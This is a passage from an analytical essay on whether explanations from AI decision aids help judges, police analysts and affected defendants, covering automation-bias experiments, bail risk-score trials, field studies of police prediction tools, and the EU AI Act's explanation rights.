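| Response to the advice: chose "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |

The 66% in the top row describes people who had not yet seen the wrong advice, so the comparison in that row measures the harm the advice does rather than the benefit of asking people to decide first. Once both groups had seen the advice, 43% and 34% were correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deciding first did not protect people from the wrong advice, since seventeen fewer people in the group that decided first were right after seeing it than before.

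Few people accepted the wrong advice outright. Far more settled for "medium", even though all seven witnesses agreed. Counting only acceptance would have shown little automation bias and missed most of the harm to people's judgements.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Participants gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the average was 80 among people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and 71 among those who had. Correct advice moved judgements by only two to four points.

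Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice does serious harm and that right advice helps less than one might expect. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second may be due to their choice of cases, where the evidence was so one-sided that most people needed no help. The first experiment included some ambiguous statements, and 63% of participants who had seen right advice judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

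The effect on verdicts is also uncertain. A juror who moves from 18 to 28 would still acquit, because conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same shift could matter more for a decision with a lower threshold, such as whether to keep a suspect in custody before trial.

Other experiments are more favourable to deciding first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and another afterwards, were the most accurate. In another experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and others, people who had already predicted whether a defendant would reoffend seldom changed their minds. They also knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, so deciding first may not have been the reason.

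Early help from AI may be more useful when it gives people material to work with. In 2026, four University of Minnesota professors (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*) ran a trial with about 100 law students. According to the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset and the other used it only to edit finished work. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later, even after they had lost access to it. These students were synthesising legal materials and applying rules, whereas the Spanish volunteers received a one-word verdict. A summary of the case law leaves the student to reach a conclusion and gives her something to question along the way, which a one-word verdict does not.

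### Risk scores without reasons

Trials with real judges have mostly tested risk scores rather than explanations. They still provide a baseline, because an explanation can improve a judge's use of a score only if the judge considers the score at all.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most widely used score in the United States, advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. In a 30-month experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the PSA. Imai and colleagues analysed the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary of the early results, the PSA had little effect on judges' decisions.

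Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then asked whether the decisions were better. They count a decision to impose cash bail as correct if the defendant would otherwise have missed court or committed a new offence. But nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment offers a way round this, as an example with invented numbers shows.

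| | 1,000 cases without the score | 1,000 cases with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no trouble | 560 | 575 |
| Released without cash bail, then trouble | 140 | 145 |
| Cash bail imposed | 300 | 280 |

Let *H* be the number of defendants in each group who would cause no trouble if released without cash bail. Nobody knows *H*, but because chance determined the groups, it should be about the same in both. Without the score, judges needlessly imposed bail on *H* − 560 people, and with it on *H* − 575. The difference is

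(*H* − 575) − (*H* − 560) = −15,

so *H* cancels out. Judges with the score imposed 15 fewer needless bails and made five more mistaken releases, which is ten fewer errors overall. This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and Imai found that the risk score's recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. Letting either the risk score or a large language model decide alone made the decisions less accurate.

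Results from other courts are mixed. Nielsen and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the PSA in Polk County, Iowa, in which judges made both more lenient and more harsh decisions, while reoffending did not change. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a further trial in Utah, for which the researchers have all the information the judges had when deciding, including the police affidavits. A meta-analysis by Viljoen and others, covering 22 non-randomised studies and more than 1.4 million people, found slightly less use of detention where courts had introduced risk tools. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the weaker studies were left out. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that AI aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

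Prison officials in Catalonia seem to behave quite differently from participants in experiments. They use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, and only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't establish that officials defer blindly, because the 18% covers only high-risk inmates, while the 3.2% covers all assessments. If most inmates are at low risk, officials could agree with most of the tool's ratings after careful thought. Agudo and colleagues count a user study by Portela and others, on algorithm-supported predictions of recidivism, among the experiments that found little excessive compliance. Part of the gap may exist because an official who wants to change a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to approve the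 change, while a participant in an experiment can disagree freely.

### What counts as a correct legal judgement

The bail trials assess a decision by what the defendant did next, which is an objective measure but covers only part of what the law requires. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores in Virginia, where judges departed from the scores in favour of young defendants. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Overriding a high score for a 19-year-old is therefore an error if the aim is to predict crime, but may not be if the aim is a just sentence. The judges were also less lenient towards black defendants than the scores indicated, which is much harder to defend. A count of overrides does not separate these decisions from those that favoured young defendants.

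The experiments dealt with the problem in different ways.

| Study | Standard of correctness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Answers that students can find in the document | Whether the plaintiff should win |
| Worledge and colleagues | Majority of three trained annotators | Disputes about what the statute requires |
| Agudo and colleagues | Witness statements that all point the same way | Cases with conflicting evidence |
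| Ben-Michael and Imai | The defendant's later behaviour | Blame, fairness and the value of liberty |

Nielsen and colleagues asked students whether the plaintiff should win. The question had no agreed answer, so they checked only whether AI help shifted the average opinion, and it did not. This is a reasonable test for distortion, but it would miss a tool that pushed some students towards the plaintiff and an equal number away.

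The debt cases show how soon disagreement starts. Annotators had to decide whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued within four years of it. They agreed 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most cases pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.56, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 66% of the time. If the disagreements were independent slips, each annotator was wrong in about 8% of cases and the majority of three in only about 2%, so voting solves the problem. If the annotators disagreed about what the law counts as proof, the majority merely shows which reading is more popular.

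None of these studies uses hard legal questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision* (2026) tests how easily competing arguments sway a language model. It distinguishes easy questions, where researchers can check whether an argument leads to the right answer more often, from hard ones, where they have no right answer to check against.

Records from real courts do not fill the gap. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani judges access to an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. Courts with a typical share of judges who received both the assistant and training in its use resolved 6.3% more cases a year. The appeal rate, which the researchers used as one measure of quality, fell slightly. But losing parties may appeal less often because the decisions are better or because the judgments are more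 convincing, and an evaluation of explanations needs to distinguish the two.

Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by planting errors in the advice they give judges, such as a repealed time limit, a misquoted witness or a precedent that a higher court has overruled. Experts who disagree about the outcome of a case can still agree that the time limit is no longer law. Researchers would measure whether the judge notices the error and stops relying on it, whatever she finally decides. This would not cover errors of weight or fairness. For those, a panel could grade the judges' written reasons without knowing who had seen an explanation.

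### How many judges a decisive trial would need

Such a trial would compare judges who receive advice alone with judges who receive the same advice and an explanation. It should randomly assign judges rather than cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's responsiveness to a score as something the experiment's design can change. A judge who sees explanations in half her cases may learn what the tool tends to get wrong and use that knowledge in the other half, which would hide the benefit of the explanations.

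Time limits also matter. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which includes a study of people reading contracts, warns that experts with unlimited time will probably do as well alone as with AI. It recommends asking participants for a first answer, then offering the AI's prediction, and then showing the explanation before they give a final answer.

The sample depends on the size of the effect. Suppose each judge decides 20 cases and the advice is wrong in four of them. Without an explanation, judges accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. A useful explanation lowers the second figure to 30% and leaves the first unchanged, so the gap between the two widens by ten percentage points. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them in judges. The number of judges needed in each group is roughly

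*n* = 7.84 × *S* / δ²,

where δ is the change in the gap, here 0.10, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance. *S* is the sum, over right and wrong advice in both groups, of

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*,

where *p* is the rate of acceptance, *m* the number of such cases per judge and ρ the similarity between one judge's decisions, assumed to be 0.1. This gives *S* ≈ 0.196 and *n* ≈ 154, or about 310 judges in all. To detect a change of five points, the trial would need about 1,270.

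The Pakistani trial shows that a national judiciary can supply that many, but smaller countries would have to pool judges who apply different laws. Law students are easier to recruit, and 310 of them would be a large improvement on 66. But they have less experience to weigh against a tool's advice, so results from students would still need to be checked with practising judges.

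## Field studies of tools in police work

Experiments leave out much of the setting in which people make decisions at work, such as the case file, colleagues and a manager who expects staff to follow the advice. Woodhams and colleagues kept more of that setting in their evaluation of LATIS, a crime-linkage tool that researchers developed with the UK's National Crime Agency. Six analysts, three of them senior, used the tool in 16 sessions at their secure workplace, with data on real sexual offences. They could also consult the databases they normally use.

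### How analysts used the crime-linkage tool

Each session began with one offence, called the index offence, and a list of the 20 crimes the tool ranked as most likely to have the same offender. The list showed each crime's linkage probability and the five coloured cells for the features behind that probability. Analysts could then use a radar plot or the behavioural matrix to compare selected crimes with the index offence in more detail.

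The radar plot has five spokes, one for each feature, and a point further from the centre means greater similarity. It uses percentiles, so if only 4% of pairs in the database were closer together than these two crimes, their closeness would score 96. The matrix has a row for each crime and a column for each recorded behaviour, usually with several dozen columns and sometimes more than a hundred. It shows what two crimes have in common but not how unusual that is. Analysts need to know both, because a behaviour that many offenders share is weak evidence of who committed a crime.

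Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked most often at the case number, which they needed to find a crime in their other databases. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of behaviour, and much less at the other three features. Partway down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at the distance and behaviour columns.

Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the display shows analysts the factors that matter to their decisions, but eye movements are weak evidence for this. Distance and behaviour also contributed most to the scores, so their cells were probably the darkest on the screen, and one analyst commented that the strong colours drew attention. Eye tracking cannot show whether an analyst weighed a cell as a reason or just noticed it. The analysts' interest in case numbers is more informative. A case number is useful to an analyst only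 for looking up the crime, so they were using the list to decide which files to open.

The mouse data support this. The analysts opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, and on 260 of those occasions they compared the index offence with only one other crime. But their habits varied widely.

| Analyst | Openings in session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 29 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 | 20 |
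| 3 | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | Did not take part |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | Did not take part |

Analyst 4 opened the matrix once in each of the last two sessions, for 19 and 11 seconds. This analyst may have checked the crimes in another database, which the eye tracker did not cover, or may have stopped checking them closely. The finding that analysts verified the tool's suggestions therefore fits the other five analysts better than it fits all six.

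Analysts kept the matrix open for an average of 2.5 minutes at a time in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute the first drop partly to a simpler case and the second to growing familiarity with the tool. But analyst 6, who kept the matrix open for long periods, missed the third session. Among the four analysts who completed all three sessions, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6, so the second drop in the overall average resulted only from the change in who attended. That change also affects the satisfaction scores, which improved from session to session.

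In the questionnaires, the analysts rated the tool highest for being easy to use and learn. They disagreed more about whether it was useful, and especially about whether it made them more productive. That is understandable if they still had to read the file on every crime that looked promising, since the tool can only shorten the search for those crimes.

The evaluation reports no measure of whether the analysts made correct decisions. The researchers could probably have produced one, because each list contained at least one crime from the same series as the index offence. Neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. The tool also logged which crimes each analyst selected for comparison, so the team could have counted how often an analyst examined the linked crime and asked whether she then judged it to be linked. The count would have been rough, because it would have covered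 only three series, and it could not have shown how analysts react when the tool leaves the linked crime off the list.

Nobody used the tool without the coloured cells either, so the study cannot show what the explanation added. Two researchers sat in the room taking notes, and people may check more carefully than usual when they know someone is watching. The agency helped fund the work, and the managers of the analysts' unit reviewed and validated the findings.

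### Wrong data on the radar plot

During the sessions, analysts pointed out that the radar plot was displaying incorrect data. The program that calculated the values had an error, and Woodhams and colleagues discarded all their results about the plot. They do not explain how the analysts noticed, but the analysts had plenty of information to compare the plot with. For example, an analyst who has just read that two offences took place on the same street will be suspicious of a low score for closeness.

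A similar fault in the coloured cells would have been much harder to find. An analyst can check the radar plot against the case files because it shows details of the crimes, such as how far apart they were. The cells show how much each factor contributed to the model's score, which no case file records. If the program had swapped the colours for distance and time of day, an analyst might have found the result odd but could not have shown that it was wrong.

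Explanations tied to the evidence therefore let users catch errors about the crimes, but leave the other kind of error to the developers. Errors about the crimes are arguably more dangerous, since they can put an innocent person under suspicion. But an analyst who finds every date and distance on the screen correct may also come to trust the colours, which she has not checked.

Some of the analysts' own suggestions could weaken their checks. Three of the six wanted to hide matrix columns for behaviours that did not interest them, and one wanted to remove features that seemed irrelevant to the case from the ranked list. Both changes would make the screen easier to read, but a behaviour that an analyst considers unimportant may be the one that counts against the link, and she would no longer see it. A display could reduce this risk by marking hidden columns in which the two crimes differ.

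The method would also work for evaluating language-model tools that summarise case files with links to the original documents. A log of clicks would show how often investigators open the source of a claim, as the LATIS log did for the matrix. Researchers would also need someone to read the whole file to find out what the investigators missed, because the summary would not link to a witness statement it leaves out.

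### A question-and-answer tool for burglary predictions

The state police in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, use a system called SKALA, which estimates every week how likely burglaries are in each residential area. Regional analysts evaluate the predictions and forward them, and they eventually reach patrol officers. Analysts with questions could read SKALA's FAQs or ask the team behind it, but they had no explainable AI (XAI) tool for individual predictions. For *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues visited three police departments in early 2025 and watched four analysts do this work. A few weeks later, each analyst spent about an hour with a tool that answers questions about the predictions.

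The analyst selects an area on a map and clicks on a prepared question, and the tool replies in ordinary sentences. Depending on the question, it uses LIME, counterfactuals or anchors. An anchor is a small set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the values of the other features. For example, "at least three burglaries within 500 metres in the past two weeks" would be an anchor if the model classed almost every area that met this condition as at risk.

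These methods examine a model, but the researchers could not access SKALA's for compliance reasons, so they trained a surrogate on historical data and what they call the original model's labels. The paper does not define these labels, but they were almost certainly SKALA's own risk classes, not records of where burglaries later happened. One sign of this is that the highest class came from rules that SKALA applies after its model has run. If so, the surrogate's test results measure its fidelity to SKALA, not whether either model predicted burglaries correctly.

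Recall is the share of SKALA's risk areas that the surrogate also flagged, and precision is the share of the surrogate's risk areas that SKALA also flagged. In some regions, recall was 0.25 and precision about 0.63, while in others they were 0.51 and 0.22. The table applies these figures to every 100 areas that SKALA flagged.

| | Regions with a cautious surrogate | Regions with a less cautious surrogate |
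|---|---|---|
| Flagged by SKALA | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by both | 25 | 51 |
| Flagged by SKALA only | 75 | 49 |
| Flagged by the surrogate only | about 15 | about 181 |

Analysts usually want to know why SKALA flagged an area. In the first group of regions, the surrogate would have classed three out of four flagged areas as safe, so it could not explain those warnings. In the second group, it missed about half of the flagged areas and flagged many that SKALA had not.

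The summary score hides most of this. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which gives 0.36 for the first group and 0.31 for the second. Beer and colleagues report averages between 0.60 and 0.66, because they also count the areas without risk, where the surrogate must have scored around 0.9. Simple agreement would look better still. If SKALA flagged 40 of 1,000 areas (an invented number), the cautious surrogate would flag ten of these and about six others. It would disagree with SKALA about only 36 areas and so reach a fidelity of 96%, despite missing 30 of the 40 areas that anyone would ask about.

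Even where the two models gave the same output, they may have relied on different features. The researchers kept only the ten of 120 features most closely associated with the labels, so the tool's explanations could never include the other 110. LIME's explanations were a further approximation.

Beer and colleagues found that the analysts generally considered the explanations accurate. Two of them said the tool had improved their understanding of SKALA's model, particularly by showing the factors behind its predictions. But those factors came from the surrogate model, and the analysts had no way to compare the explanations with the real one. Their impression of accuracy is therefore not evidence that the explanations were faithful to SKALA's model. A tool with the same surrogate in daily use could give a whole department a confident but mistaken idea of how the predictions are made.

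Beer and colleagues accept that their results depend on how faithful the surrogate was, but consider its performance good enough for studying how analysts respond to such a tool. That seems fair for questions about language and layout. They are more cautious about the counterfactuals, which some analysts found hard to follow even when they understood the words. The surrogate may have produced strange counterfactuals.

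### Statistics and police categories

The analysts most often had trouble with the surrogate's ten features, which were quantities such as the number of offences within a certain radius and period, or the average time between them. They called this language too scientific. They thought about burglary in terms of seasons, times of day, types of offence and the people who live in an area. They also could not understand the question about anchors. One analyst wanted to know why SKALA had not flagged a particular area, which the tool could not explain.

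One analyst said an explanation would make sense if it said, for example, that burglars ignore an area because its residents have little money and don't own expensive watches. This is easy to follow, but it is a theory about burglars, and none of the surrogate's ten features concerned watches or income. A tool that gave this explanation would be inventing a plausible story. It could instead report that there had been three burglaries within 300 metres in ten days, when the area normally has one a month. This stays close to the feature, uses words an officer would use and lets her look up the three burglaries.

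Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem, because the analysts also distinguished between what interested them and what they needed for their job. Knowing that the average gap between offences had shrunk might satisfy their curiosity about SKALA, but it would not help a patrol decide when to go or what to look for. The Dutch staff whom Herrewijnen and colleagues interviewed had similar priorities. Two of the German analysts said they would use the tool selectively, to answer questions from others or to understand the model better, and two thought it could help newcomers.

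Beer and colleagues also raise an organisational problem, which they describe with the sociological term "uncertainty absorption". When one department passes a decision to another, it normally leaves out the doubts behind it so that the second department can get on with its own work. SKALA does this when it sends out a warning that an area is at risk. An explanation brings the doubts back, for example by showing that the warning depends on two burglaries five weeks apart, and somebody then has to decide whether that is enough. This helps if the analyst has the time and authority to hold back a weak prediction. If she has neither, it only makes her uneasy about forwarding it.

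The study was not designed to test whether explanations changed what analysts forwarded. The analysts evaluated the predictions without the tool in the first session and made no operational decisions with it in the second.

### Intelligence officers who replaced the predictions

Doubts about a prediction can also disappear when someone rewrites it before it reaches the person who acts on it. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2021) studied for 31 months how a Dutch police department used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). Intelligence officers had to explain the predictions to local police managers, who did not work with the system's map themselves. The officers had previously spent most of their time searching databases.

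At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a document, which meant selecting a time slot from a menu 168 times for each weekly overview. The managers found these lists too long and wanted to know the likely causes of the crimes. The officers therefore asked the system's developers which variables each prediction was based on, and one said that even the top three would help. Another explained that if an area was at risk because of many recent crimes, the police could patrol it, but if it was at risk because its residents were wealthy, it would make more sense to warn them and get them to improve their locks.

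The developers provided a list of all the variables, but not their importance in any given prediction. They argued that the calculation was so complex that it probably went beyond human reasoning. This is hard to accept, because CAS used logistic regression, which is an interpretable method. For an area with a probability *p* of crime, the model calculates

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇,

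where each *x* is one of 47 variables, such as the number of burglaries in the past two weeks or the average house price, and each *b* is its weight. The contribution of a variable, compared with an average area, is its weight multiplied by how far the area's value lies from the average. A short program could have calculated all 47 contributions and printed the three largest.

Such a list would have shown whether a prediction came mainly from recent crimes or from population data, which is what the intelligence officer wanted to know. But several of the variables overlap, such as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one, so their separate contributions may be rather arbitrary. A large contribution from house prices also would not prove that wealth attracted the burglars. The distance between the two groups, who worked in different buildings and met about twice a year,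 was a bigger obstacle to an explanation than the mathematics.

Without an explanation, the intelligence officers looked for reasons in police records and talked to colleagues who knew the areas. They reduced an average of 28 time slots to five and 56 locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This probably made the advice easier to believe, but it also removed the predictions most likely to give the police new information.

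The officers then added details such as possible suspects, outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners. Managers liked this advice much better. But the officers had found these justifications themselves, and nobody knew whether the details had anything to do with the prediction. Adding suspects also undid a safeguard, because the developers had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling.

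Searching the records did reveal one apparent flaw in CAS, which often predicted burglaries for the morning. People who come home from work to find a broken window can usually give only a range of times for the burglary, for example 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The intelligence officers worked out that CAS counted the start of that range as the time of the crime. If ten burglaries with this range were spread evenly across it, CAS would place all ten between 8 a.m. and noon, although only four happened then. A list of important variables would not have exposed this error, because it arose before the data reached the model. The developers rejected the officers' alternative and defended their own method as the only scientifically proven one.

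In the end, the intelligence officers had their IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past crimes and made no predictions. They drew their own conclusions from it and sometimes checked CAS afterwards to see whether its predictions matched. Used this way, CAS could confirm an opinion but was unlikely to change one. Selten and colleagues observed a similar pattern with a mock system. The managers received a single slide with a recommendation and no source. They usually followed the recommendation and did not notice that CAS was no longer part of the process.

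Waardenburg and colleagues do not measure whether the intelligence officers' recommendations were better than the predictions they replaced. The local police won an award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But the officers were already deleting and rewriting most of its output by then, and burglary may have been falling for other reasons, so the drop does not show that either the algorithm or the officers' judgement worked.

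### Amsterdam, Berlin and the freedom to disagree

The Dutch intelligence officers could replace the predictions because nobody checked whether the officers had followed them. Police in Berlin had much less freedom. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared the use of CAS in Amsterdam with that of KrimPro, Berlin's system for predicting burglary, by interviewing people at several levels of both organisations and reading policy documents.

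Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a summary of the comparison, describes how each system works. KrimPro divides Berlin into squares of 400 by 400 metres and calculates a risk score for each one every day. A square marked as high-risk keeps that status for three days. Local police receive the results as coloured maps. The local staff had no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, yet they reported strong pressure to follow its advice. In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists combine the predictions from CAS with their own knowledge in weekly reports and daily briefings. Their organisation insists that they use CAS but, unlike Berlin, does not monitor whether they do.

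Meijer and colleagues call Berlin's arrangement an algorithmic cage and Amsterdam's an algorithmic colleague. The two systems are technically very similar, so the researchers conclude that the technology does not determine how a police force will use it. The comparison supports this, but two cities are too few to show which difference between them mattered. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, also found that KrimPro shapes professional assessments and centralises control. Two of its three authors also worked on the comparison, so the studies are not fully independent.

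These arrangements affect what an explanation can achieve. Suppose a square in Berlin is red because of three recent burglaries, and a local officer knows that the burglar is now in custody. An explanation would let her see that the reason no longer applies, but this doesn't help her if her superiors still expect her to patrol there. In Amsterdam, an intelligence specialist with the same information could leave the square out of the briefing. Like the specialist, participants in most experiments can reject advice without having to answer for it. A benefit found in such an experiment might disappear in a force that works like Berlin's.

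*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* offers a way to account for such differences. It treats a well-designed explanation as one of several factors that move a person towards appropriate reliance, and proposes a model for identifying the others within a particular organisation, including characteristics of the individual and the task. The field studies suggest some of these factors. Officers need time and access to records to cross-check a recommendation, which the British analysts had, and permission to reject it, which Berlin's local police largely lacked. Experience probably also matters, since someone who knows an area can recognise a reason that no longer holds.

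She also has to know where the recommendation came from. The Dutch managers had the authority to question the advice they received, but the slide they saw no longer had any connection with CAS. Even an accurate explanation of the system's prediction would not have explained the advice they were about to follow.

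## Statutes, court cases and audits: can an affected person use the explanation?

A suspect can't phone the intelligence officers to ask where a recommendation came from, as the Dutch managers could have. If a tool's advice leads to his arrest or a longer sentence, he learns only what the law obliges the police or the prosecutor to tell him. He may get an explanation of the output, which helps him understand why he is in court, but to show that the output is wrong he needs other information, such as the tool's error rate or the names it ranked below his. European statutes deal mostly with explanations, while American defendants have fought for the other information case by case, with mixed results.

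### What the AI Act promises, and to whom

The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the body that uses it, such as a police force that buys a risk score, the deployer. *Article 13*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer. The provider's instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Where relevant, they must also describe how to collect and interpret the system's logs. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and the article prescribes no particular kind of explanation. Nearly all of this information would be useful to a defence lawyer, but the provider gives the instructions to the police.

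AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires the system's design to enable the people who supervise it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. A product can meet these requirements even if the organisation using it discourages staff from overriding it. In Berlin, an option to override the burglary maps might not have eased the pressure that local officers reported. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But police use is exempt where EU or national law considers this check disproportionate.

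Only AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

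A prison service might reply that the tool rated a prisoner as high-risk and that the board gave most weight to this rating and to a fight in March, which seems to cover both points. The prisoner could dispute the fight, but he would not know how often the tool is wrong or what someone had entered about him.

The right also has exceptions under other EU and national laws, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a similar one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical impact may be limited, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right and because this one covers only high-risk systems. The overlap with the GDPR matters less in policing, since the GDPR does not govern how police process data to investigate crime. But the limit to high-risk systems matters more, because several of the tools that police use most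 are probably not high-risk.

### The tools that fall outside

The Act lists its sensitive uses in Annex III, and the Commission has published examples of how it interprets the list. The table draws on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Tool | High-risk in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Links crimes by time, place and method | No |
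| Predicts where burglaries will happen | No, unless it profiles individuals |
| Matches marks on a bullet to a database | No |
| Checks whether a photograph has been altered | Yes |
| Scores a detained person's risk of reoffending | Yes |
| Singles out possible suspects from personal data | Yes |
| Selects precedents for the facts before a judge | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword | No |

The Commission's description of the crime-linkage system closely fits the British analysts' tool. It says the system's forecasts are not linked to a particular individual, which is true when the analyst opens the list. But once the police have arrested someone for one of the offences, a link to a second offence implicates him in that one too. On this reading he would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the link, although a person whose reoffending score affected his release would. The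 distinction between bullets and photographs is just as hard to justify to a defendant. A match between a bullet and his gun may be the most damaging claim in the trial, yet the Commission treats the software as a means of searching a database.

The Dutch fraud intake tool is harder to classify. The nearest example is a chatbot on a police website, which the Commission puts outside the list because the chatbot provides general information. The two are only loosely comparable, because the intake tool applies criminal law to one buyer's story.

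None of this is settled law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### A right that has started without its subject

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and Article 86 has no later date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list. It also postponed the rule that makes those uses high-risk. A person has therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the rule that defines which systems it covers does not yet apply.

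The amended transitional rule makes it difficult to argue that Article 86 needs only its direct reference to the Annex III list to apply. Under that rule, the Act covers systems put into service before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 in any case. Every tool in use in December 2026 belongs to that older group, so a prisoner who asked today for an explanation of his reoffending score would probably have to rely on some other law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but for an unchanged police tool that could be 2030.

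The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. Under another change, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. A defendant has no such power, so his best route to the test results may be to persuade one of these bodies to request them.

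### The Law Enforcement Directive

Police forces in the EU must already follow the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs personal data in criminal matters. Its Article 11 forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no right by itself. A suspect can ask what data the police hold about him and where they came from. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not entitle him to ask about the logic of an automated decision, and states may restrict his access to protect an investigation.

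Police forces can also argue that Article 11 does not apply because nearly all their tools leave the last step to a person, so the decision is not solely automated. The Court of Justice narrowed this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores under the GDPR. It held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the bank that receives it draws strongly on it. Whether the same holds for police data is an open question. If it does, the Catalan prison officials who rarely disagree with their risk tool might have to show that they do more than confirm its ratings.

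A 2022 ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, comes closer to police work. It concerned automated checks of airline passengers against criteria for identifying terrorists and serious criminals. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change those criteria without human intervention. It observed that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then lose an effective remedy. The authorities need not reveal the criteria to the passenger before the case reaches court, but the passenger must understand enough about how they work to decide whether to bring one. In court, the judge must be able to examine both the criteria and the program, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless national security is at stake. This is one of the few European rulings that treat an explanation as a step towards testing the claim.

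### Risk scores and trade secrets

The leading US case on secret scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS bar charts that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the charts when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis could see the charts and the answers behind them, but not how the answers were weighted, which the maker treated as a trade secret.

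The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers, which came from public records and from him, and that the score was only one of several considerations. It told judges not to use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, for example that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

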